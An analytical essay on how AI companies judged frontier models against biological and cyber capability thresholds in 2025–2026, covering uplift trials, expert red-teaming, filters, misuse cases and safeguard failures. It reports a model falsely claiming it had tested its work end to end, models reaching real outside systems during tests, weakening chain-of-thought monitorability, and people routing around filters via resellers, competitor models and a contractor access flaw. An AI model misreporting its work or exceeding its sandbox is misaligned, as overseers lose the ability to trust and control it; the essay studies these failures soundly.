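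Scores may predict more for trained scientists, who are better able to use a model's advice. In Anthropic's 2026 trials, biologists with PhDs reportedly scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it. Their written work still contained serious flaws, and none of these trials measured how much AI improved trained scientists' success in a laboratory. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio have shown that GPT-5 could suggest improvements to a standard laboratory procedure, but their project had no comparison group and so did not measure uplift.

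There is even less evidence about the well-resourced teams that CB-2 describes. Experts are difficult to recruit, and METR points out that success at novel research is hard to define and that the work needs closer oversight. Companies therefore have better evidence about novices, for whom practical skill is the greatest obstacle, than about the people who could do the most with a model's advice.

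A practical result doesn't by itself show how much a company should change its view of the danger. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3% before they saw the laboratory result and 0.2% afterwards. The median would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. The forecasters expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to roughly double the risk, presumably because novices are only one source of risk and lack more than laboratory skill.

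## What the labs relied on when models came near a threshold

Companies rarely have results from a laboratory trial of a new model when they decide how to release it. Anthropic and OpenAI have made several such decisions since 2025 about models close to a threshold, and the evidence they relied on changed as the models improved.

### Precautions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. It was unsure whether the model had reached the threshold that required them, but it used them because it could not rule out the danger. The gain in the company's planning trial was only about half its warning level, so the result was not a reason to add them.

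The ASL-3 safeguards include automated filters that check conversations as they happen, vetting of users who ask for exemptions, and controls against theft of the model's weights. In February 2026, Anthropic still applied lighter safeguards to the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, so the decision did distinguish between models. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026.

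In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. A month later it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run programs for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. It had not done so for any earlier model. OpenAI said it did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

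This has since become Anthropic's standing approach to CB-1. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. The automated tests for CB-1 can therefore hardly change the classification, and their results have become hard to interpret. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, although the less capable Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the lower score to Mythos 5's shorter answers, which left out steps that earn points.

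By September the results depended on how Anthropic ran the tests. On the old version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5 had scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 0.56. When Anthropic updated the test to suit newer models, the order reversed, with Opus 5 scoring 0.55 and Mythos 5 0.59. The company also plans to retire a third CB-1 test because it doubts that a good score is good evidence that the model's answers would work in reality.

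### Mythos 5 at the border of CB-2

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, though it placed the model "near the border" and called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced actors any uplift in producing novel weapons. In June, it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give such actors significant uplift. Both times, it reached the same verdict on the threshold and described the risk as "low", though in June it added that the risk was higher than for any previous model.

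The rewording of CB-2 two weeks earlier may have mattered here. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes close to the significant help described in the old version, but that version also set a higher minimum severity, so it isn't certain that the model would have crossed the old threshold.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 came from a beneficial exercise in plant science. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI models. Each pair had 16 hours to devise a research plan. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

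With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5) if specialist knowledge made no difference. The result is therefore consistent with the model cancelling out the specialists' advantage, but it can't rule out a moderate advantage that happened not to show. Every team also had the model, so nobody could see how far apart the two kinds of team would have been without it.

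Anthropic ran its two automated tests for CB-2 with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The tests use unpublished data to measure how well a model predicts and designs biological sequences. On one, Mythos 5 made better predictions than at least 90% of the 57 people who had taken it. Anthropic calls success on these tests "necessary but insufficient" for the abilities it worries about, so the tests were no longer useful for the decision once models scored well.

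Anthropic argued that the model had not crossed the threshold, relying mainly on weaknesses that experts had noticed. The model combined and extended published work reliably but rarely had ideas that reviewers thought were new. It carried on with plans after detecting flaws in them, and it overlooked how errors build up over a long project. These weaknesses bear directly on whether the model could replace a leading specialist, because a team that relied on it would still need someone with the judgment to correct it.

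Two of Anthropic's other reasons are less useful for telling models apart. The company gave less weight to impressive test results because AI tends to do worse in real work than on tests, and it noted that getting a model to do its best scientific work takes expertise. Both points are plausible, but Anthropic could make them about almost any future model, including one that had crossed the threshold.

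### The same verdict in September and November

Anthropic repeated the plant-science exercise for Mythos 5.1, this time with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. Anthropic reported that the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The consultancy that ran the exercise concluded that generalists with the model largely overcome the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed. The company still judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, because the weaknesses it had found in Mythos 5 remained and red-teaming had revealed two more. The model sometimes misrepresented published findings, and it was bad at judging how specific a laboratory plan needed to be.

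Expert red-teamers also rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to consulting a world-leading one. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. A rating of 4 is the closest thing to a fixed standard in these decisions, since CB-2 is about replacing world-leading specialists. But Anthropic has not said whether a 4 would mean that a model had crossed the threshold, or how many experts would have to give one.

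Anthropic gave the red-teamers an earlier version of the model, without the usual training to decline harmful requests, so that refusals wouldn't hide its abilities. It suspects that this version had somewhat worse judgment than the finished model. Because the decision relied on the model's poor judgment, testing the earlier version may have made the finished model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic says it found similar weaknesses in the finished model, but that using the earlier version modestly reduces its confidence.

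In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings from the model's system card. Anthropic had set teams two new research problems, with 16 participants on each. Graders estimated that the submissions on one problem would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with the weaker Opus 5.5. But no submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how new its ideas were.

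These figures show improvement from one model to the next on the same kind of task, but they are not comparable with the earlier series. The average estimate for Mythos 5 was 72.5 days on a different problem, so it is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 is less capable. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably does not cross CB-2, but he complains that Anthropic has not made clear what kind of higher number would have changed its mind. He also doubts that Anthropic's method will identify in advance the model that does cross.

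### What outside reviewers could check

MCNAIR, which had noted the lack of new automated tests for CB-2 since May, reviewed the rest of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the decision relied too heavily on the subjective views of perhaps fewer than ten experts, including only three for chemistry.

The number of experts matters because people differ in how much help they can get from a model. Suppose one expert in five could get world-leading help from it. A panel of three would include no such person about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and a panel of ten about one time in nine. With three people, a single low rating can also greatly lower the average. If the two favourable chemists both gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, the median was 3 but the average was only 2. Anthropic involved more people in its research exercises for Mythos 5.2, but that does not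 show that it used more weapons experts.

MCNAIR also suspected that one of the automated tests had understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours and up to a million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. MCNAIR priced the tokens at $50 and a suitable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. At those prices, the people's budget was 6 to 15 times the model's, more than MCNAIR's own estimate of 2 to 10 times. Anthropic partly answers the objection with a second version of the task, in which models had 24 hours, twice as many tokens and earlier attempts to learn from. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in that version, which also suggests that the standard version does not show the most the model can do.

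MCNAIR's most serious criticism was that nobody outside Anthropic had assessed its conclusion. Anthropic had outside specialists test the model and grade its work, but they did not judge whether the resulting evidence was sufficient. MCNAIR thought the minimum should be the kind of review described in a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports. An assessor would see all the unpublished data behind a decision, ask the company follow-up questions, and publish its own conclusions about the risk. The assessor could find out, for example, whether the chemist who gave a 0 had used the model badly or had noticed something the other two missed.

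### Fable 5's biology blocks

Anthropic added safeguards without waiting for a model to cross CB-2. It released Mythos 5 to the public as Fable 5, the same model with extra filters, and kept the less restricted version for vetted users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a filter detected a biology question, a less capable model answered it.

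Anthropic expected this to frustrate people with harmless questions, but went ahead because misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic and developing more precise filters first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. On 7 August 2026 it narrowed the filters, after rewriting their rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. Fable 5 could now answer questions about symptoms or laboratory results, but it still did not answer questions in fields such as virology and toxicology, so professional biologists could not use it for much of their work.

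The burden fell largely on people who posed no danger, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warned. Anthropic has reduced this burden but not removed it. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the public version still has strong biology safeguards, but organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to the other version.

In practice, Anthropic now has a level between CB-1 and CB-2 that its policy does not describe. It classified Opus 5, released in July, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, the same as Mythos 5. Yet it applies the broader biology filters only to the Mythos and Fable models, because it considers them more capable.

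Anthropic also used different standards of proof for its two thresholds. It counted a model as having crossed CB-1 unless it could rule that out. For CB-2, it seems to have used something like a balance-of-evidence standard, which counts a model as having crossed only if the evidence on balance shows that it has. Under these standards, a model with a 30% chance of having crossed each threshold would count as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, so it had not ruled out that the model had crossed CB-2.

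There is a case for treating the thresholds differently, since a false alarm about CB-2 might lead to very expensive protections, and the extra filters already covered much of the danger from ordinary users. But CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, and filters do nothing against a team that steals the model. Anthropic kept its existing security controls for Mythos 5, and conceded that a determined and highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritizing this.

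### Judging automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but the company has relied largely on staff impressions to assess its models. In February 2026 it rated the risk very low, based partly on a survey of people who had used Opus 4.6.

METR examined this evidence in May and found that the survey provided little information about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone.

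METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in an important field. It could also draw on unpublished material from an earlier review, which it lists as a draft of an internal assessment and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. The lack of public reports is reassuring about a model that has been in use for months, but a company has no such evidence before it releases a new model.

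For later models, Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The models were not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of progress caused by AI. To support the first reason, it described five mistakes by Mythos 5. In one, the model told its user that it had tested a piece of work end to end when it had not. Examples like this show that the model can fail in ways a good researcher would not, but not how often it does, or whether it would have to stop failing entirely before it could speed up research dramatically. By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating from very low to low and noted that it was less confident than before.

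In November, Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. According to him, METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps by as much as 3. The estimate does not settle the argument, because 1.9 is just under a doubling and 3 is well over it. It also does not show how progress compares with the fastest earlier rate, which matters under the July wording. A numerical threshold can still leave the decision to judgment if the uncertainty in the measurement is larger than the gap between the estimate and the threshold.

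### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI reached its decision about Astra much faster. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and the views of experts.

Four weeks later, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a final cybersecurity rating of Critical, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and had built working attacks on them.

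This evidence is much closer to the threshold than anything available for CB-2, because Astra had done much of what the threshold describes in real software. Testers could see that the attacks worked, whereas nobody could test the biological plans that Mythos 5 produced. Some judgment was still necessary because the definition refers to many critical systems and to a model that works without human intervention.

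In August, OpenAI announced a pause on only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, which implies that activities meeting them could continue. This was narrower than the halt to development that OpenAI's framework requires until the company has specified Critical safeguards. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the release in early September and said Astra had been paused a month earlier, which makes the pause sound more complete than it was.

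OpenAI could defend the partial pause in two ways. First, the framework's instruction applies to models that reach the Critical threshold, and in August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached it but had not yet found that it had. Second, the framework calls for the company to specify safeguards, not to finish building them, and OpenAI immediately published a list of measures, including isolated testing environments, restrictions on network access, stronger protection of the weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent.

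The first defence is weaker than it looks, because a rule against developing a dangerous model without safeguards protects nobody while the company is still deciding whether the model is dangerous. The second depends on whether the measures on the list amounted to safeguards of a Critical standard. OpenAI described them as stricter controls for "higher-capability models" but did not say whether they met that standard, or which work on Astra continued. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the company followed its own instruction, though it clearly took some measures quickly.

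One of the measures, OpenAI's monitoring of Astra's chain of thought, may also be less dependable than it seemed in August. The monitors read the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts and alert the company to risky behaviour. According to InfoQ, the September system card reports a substantial decline in how well such reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI studied the problem with help from the UK's AI Security Institute, but it released the model knowing about the weakness.

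### Whether judgment is closer to severity

As models became too capable for the tests, companies relied instead on experts' opinions and on statements that they could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. Outsiders can check much more about some of these decisions than others.

| Decision | What carried most weight | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and known weapons, 2025 | Inability to rule the danger out | The trial's result, but not how Anthropic scored it |
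| Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and CB-2, 2026 | Experts' accounts of the models' weaknesses | Summaries of ratings and exercises |
| Automated research, 2026 | Staff impressions and the rate of progress | Public evidence, plus some unpublished material in METR's case |
| Astra and Critical, 2026 | Working attacks on real software | The flaws themselves, once their makers know of them |

Expert judgment has advantages over the tests it replaced. A red-teamer can follow a whole plan and notice that one bad assumption ruins it, which a set of separate questions would miss. The weaknesses Anthropic considered disqualifying are also the ones that matter for its threat model, since poor strategic judgment could plausibly limit a team without a leading specialist. In this respect, the decisions now follow the written thresholds more closely.

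The labs have not moved much closer to measuring severity. Anthropic's red-teamers scored how much the model helped and how feasible the resulting plan was, but they did not score how much harm the plan would do. OpenAI's August statement about Astra gave no estimate of deaths or damage. Both companies took the severity of the harm as given when they wrote their thresholds, then assessed how close the model was to the ability described.

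Severity had more influence on the safeguards. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions because misuse could be catastrophic, even though it believed Fable 5 was below the relevant threshold. That is a sensible response to a small chance of enormous harm. However, the policy gave no reason to expect it, and Anthropic could have decided otherwise without breaking a commitment.

gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, a machine-written summary of an online essay, sets out why judgments about thresholds like CB-2 may lean towards "not crossed". To say that a model has crossed, a company needs evidence that covers nearly the whole process of making and using a weapon, and it would be unethical to collect all of it. To say that the model has not crossed, the company only has to point to one part that is missing or uncertain. Anthropic's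 reasoning about the three Mythos models fits this description, although the missing part may well have been a genuine obstacle each time.

The proposed remedy is to keep the existing thresholds and add warning levels below them. Each level would depend on something a company can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model or how often a person has to correct it, and the company would commit in advance to the safeguards required at that level. Critics fault capability thresholds in general for following what can be measured, and the warning levels would do so openly. This is less of a fault in a warning level, provided that the main threshold stays at the point of severe harm and the company replaces a measure once models become too capable for it to be useful.

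Anthropic could commit to applying the broader biology filters to a model if generalists using it match specialists in an exercise like the one it ran in June. The filters on Fable 5 would then have followed from a rule that outsiders could read beforehand. With only six teams, chance results would sometimes trigger the filters, but a false alarm would just deny some users biology answers until the result could be checked in a larger exercise.

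## Where misuse and harm have appeared

Records of misuse show what some people have tried to do with a model, rather than what tests and expert panels estimate they could do. The fullest public record is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published such evidence before.

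### Scientists with hidden purposes

The people in the biological cases were working scientists, and in at least four cases the research had links to a state. The scientists used Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it, often through resellers. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and does not claim that anyone intended harm. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, is therefore stronger than Anthropic's own account.

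None of the scientists used a Fable or Mythos model. Filters blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so one scientist used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from its weakest class of models, and exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic thinks the scientist got mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning. In another case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, and the filters did not stop it.

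Anthropic could not tell whether the work was legitimate, because the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone. A careful weapons programme would present its work as medicine or defence, and its scientists might believe this themselves. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

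Anthropic therefore looked at the circumstances. In one case, apparently civilian research was planned at a military institute. In another, a scientist told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. Such signs justify an investigation, but they also have innocent explanations. For example, a scientist in an unsupported region has to hide their location to use Claude, whatever they are working on. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

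### What the cases show about novices

The companies' most widely shared threshold concerns novices, but all five cases involve trained people. Five cases cannot show how common each kind of user is, so they are only weak evidence that companies are guarding against the wrong group. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel activity it had found, and says the cases are not typical of misuse. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it banned 1.45 million accounts for all kinds of violations in the second half of 2025.

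Anthropic's methods for finding misuse may also favour cases about scientists. Using Claude from an unsupported region breaks the company's rules, so investigators have a reason to examine such an account even if its conversations look harmless. The 30-day search covered state institutions, where most users would be professionals. Neither method would draw attention to a novice with an ordinary account in a supported country.

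Suppose 50 novices and 10 scientists seek dangerous help, and a company notices 2% of the novices and half of the scientists. It would find one novice and five scientists, even though novices outnumbered scientists five to one.

Novices may also be absent from the case studies because the safeguards against them work. Anthropic designed its biological filters to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A novice who asks openly, gets no answer and gives up is unlikely to be written up.

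The cases are better evidence about the safeguards that follow from a threshold. In two of the five, the filters let most of the work through. Anthropic says this was by design, because the work did not concern the known weapons that the filters cover. A company that designs its filters around a threshold for novices may leave specialists largely unhindered. These scientists were more like the well-resourced teams in CB-2 than like novices, but none of the models they used had crossed the CB-2 threshold, so Anthropic's policy did not require the protections attached to it.

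The scientists' efforts to get round the controls suggest that they found Claude useful, which fits the view of biosecurity specialists who worry more about trained people than about novices. But the cases do not show how much uplift Claude gave, since nobody knows how the research would have gone without it. Anthropic sees the cases as evidence that research programmes with links to hostile states routinely evade its controls, not as evidence of an imminent threat.

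Many security experts still worry about less-skilled actors. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, describe an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Seventy per cent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw lower barriers for less-skilled actors and states as the main threat. This is informed opinion about the future, so a handful of cases from the past year does not refute it.

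Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot allow beneficial work and block harmful work in highly technical fields, because they cannot reliably identify a user's intent. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Their success will depend on how well a company can check who its users are, which no capability threshold covers.

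### Filters that were not running

A threshold can require safeguards, but it does not show whether they are working. Anthropic introduced its biological filters in May 2025 but left them off for its contractors for eleven months. During that time, according to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the filters and the logging of suspicious conversations, so no reviewer saw those conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out even the novices that CB-1 describes. Anthropic thinks a hostile actor could probably have got a job testing the models for dangerous abilities.

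Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use.

This is reassuring about the 62 transcripts, but less so about the red-teaming ones, where an infiltrator would have been hardest to notice. If 20 of the 378 had involved real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 18% chance of missing them all. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 flagging the right conversations.

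Even a perfect review of the 133 million exchanges could reveal little about very rare attackers, because the exchanges came from only 50,000 people. If one person in 10 million would attempt a biological attack, as in the earlier example, the expected number among 50,000 contractors is 0.005. Anthropic would almost certainly have found no such attacker, no matter how dangerous the models would be if one used them.

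Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It is more concerned that the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar gaps exist, and Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right worry. Anthropic has revised its rating of the biological and chemical risk as of February 2026 from "very low" to "low" because it had originally overlooked the contractors' platforms. The models were no more capable than it had thought in February, so a rating based only on their abilities would not have changed.

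A second failure affected a stronger model, Mythos Preview. In spring 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route on the day it confirmed the problem.

### Other models and copies

Users refused by one company can also turn to another. In the first biological case, a platform served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not operate. Its developer set it up to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator regained access within days.

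Anthropic's safeguards stopped Claude from answering, but how much this reduced the danger depended on what the competitor's model could do and which requests it would refuse. A company that tests only its own model against a threshold will not learn this.

Safeguards can also disappear when someone copies a model's abilities through distillation, or training another model on its answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges of this kind between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic's own research found that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the answers it learned from contain little about those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat this research. If the finding holds, a model's dangerous abilities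 could spread through distillation even if the company protects the model with excellent filters.

### Tests that reached real systems

Depending on how a company deploys a model, the model's abilities can cause an incident even if no user intends harm. In 2026, several labs disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had run its tests without the filters and monitoring it uses for generally available models.

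The models in Anthropic's incidents ranged from an early version of Opus 4.6 to the much stronger Mythos 5, so the danger was not limited to the company's most capable model. Anthropic also could not have learned from a higher test score that its testing environment was connected to the internet.

Anthropic was slow to detect the incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic then found an incident from January that its first review had missed. Its record of incidents had been incomplete for seven months because nobody had looked in the right place. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for more incidents.

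### Flaws found and damage done

Software flaws are much easier to count than the damage from cyberattacks. The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's search for flaws, found 10,000 critical ones in a month. The figure does not measure how much harm those flaws would have done.

Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, but a small share can still mean many attacks. If attackers kept exploiting 1% of flaws while AI doubled the number found in a year from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited would rise from 500 to 1,000.

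When a model finds more flaws in software, that software can become safer or more dangerous, depending on whether defenders or attackers use the model and how quickly someone fixes the flaws. A test of how many flaws a model can find measures neither of these factors.

Fixes for security flaws often come well after the flaws are discovered. Even then, a flaw can still do damage, because a fix protects only those who install it. Opportunistic criminals scan the internet for unpatched systems, and Anthropic found several attackers who used Claude to scan and break into systems faster.

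How soon software is fixed depends partly on who maintains it. The same AI model could therefore pose very different risks to two organisations if one relies on software from a company with a large security team and the other on a project run by a few volunteers.

The number of new flaws was also a poor measure of damage in the attacks described in Anthropic's threat report. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it, carried out some of the worst attacks. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also broke into another software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

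One operator entered most victims' systems with credentials that other people had left exposed, without needing a new flaw in well-protected software. Several companies' thresholds, by contrast, concern zero-days or well-defended targets, and OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra rested largely on the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. Anthropic thinks commentators pay too much attention to AI-developed exploits, and that the greater danger is attackers carrying out every stage of an operation faster and against more targets. Jackson and colleagues had similarly warned companies not to overlook gradual improvements in common attacks.

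Attackers also did all of this with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, whose safeguards greatly limit their use for cyber tasks. The recorded damage therefore came from less capable but less restricted models, as one would expect if attackers choose models for the help they can actually get.

Malicious use of these models extended beyond a few spectacular cases. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to develop offensive tools such as malware. The analysis does not show how many attackers Anthropic missed or how much damage each tool caused.

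It is also hard to say how much of the damage AI added. Criminals stole data and extorted companies long before they had capable models. Anthropic believes that some of these campaigns would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier, but this is its investigators' judgement, not the result of a controlled comparison. The attacks also appear to fall far short of OpenAI's main severity floor. They are good evidence that AI-assisted crime does harm below that floor, but weaker evidence that OpenAI set the floor in the wrong place.

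### Misuse that few thresholds cover

Biology and cyberattacks are only two of the seven areas in Anthropic's report. The others are influence operations, surveillance, fraud, conventional weapons and distillation, and most frameworks have no threshold for any of them.

Fraud is widespread, but the harm in each case is small. One studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 false personas on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Of the thresholds compared earlier, only Meta's cover scams. A company that sets thresholds by severity could reasonably leave scams out, because no single victim's loss approaches a catastrophe. It would still need a way to notice when many small losses add up to a large one.

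Severity is a less convincing reason to leave out conventional weapons. Anthropic describes four groups that used Claude to develop software for such weapons and two that used it for procurement or intelligence. One group, in northern Yemen, used Claude in place of human software engineers in a programme to develop guided rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon.

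Missiles can kill many people, but states and armed groups already have them, so Anthropic might think that AI provides less uplift for missiles than for novel biological weapons. The Yemeni case is a reason to check whether that is true, since the group was using AI to replace scarce staff. Anthropic developed evaluations for conventional weapons alongside the threat report and has introduced filters for weapons development. It did this without first writing a capability threshold, so recorded misuse can lead a company to act on a danger that its framework does not cover.

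### Why a quiet record proves little

No company has reported a catastrophe of the kind its thresholds describe. Such catastrophes would probably be rare even if the thresholds were badly wrong, so the lack of reports doesn't show that the thresholds are in the right place.

Anthropic's highest estimate of the risk from novel weapons is about 0.2% a year. If that is correct, the chance of two years without such an attack is 99.6%. If a badly placed threshold had raised the risk to 2% a year, the chance would still be 96%. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would, after two years without an attack, put the probability of the lower rate at only 51%.

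Waiting longer would not help much, because showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 years without an attack. The models and the people using them would change many times over that period, so the early years would be poor evidence of the risk in later ones.

The first attempt at an attack may also come long after a model makes the attack possible. Mowshowitz notes that very few people want to carry out such attacks and that they face many barriers. He thinks it likely that nobody will do so until well after AI has given some of these people the ability. A company that waited for an attack before lowering its threshold would then have left it too high throughout the delay.

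If a novice caused mass casualties with help from a model that a company had placed below its threshold for novices, that would be strong evidence that the company had set the threshold too high or tested the model badly. A year without such an attack would not be equally strong evidence that the threshold is right.

Data on more frequent events can improve the estimates behind a threshold. Companies can count attempts to evade their controls and failures of their filters, and measure how long each failure takes to discover. These data help estimate how many people try to misuse a model and how many of them the safeguards stop, which capability tests do not measure. Evidence of what state-backed programmes are doing could also show whether Anthropic underestimates how likely large states are to attempt a novel weapon, as Mowshowitz thinks.

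Those counts will be incomplete. Some of the scientists in the first biological case used Claude through a service that kept no record of their conversations, and a developer cannot monitor what people do with a model once they have downloaded its weights.
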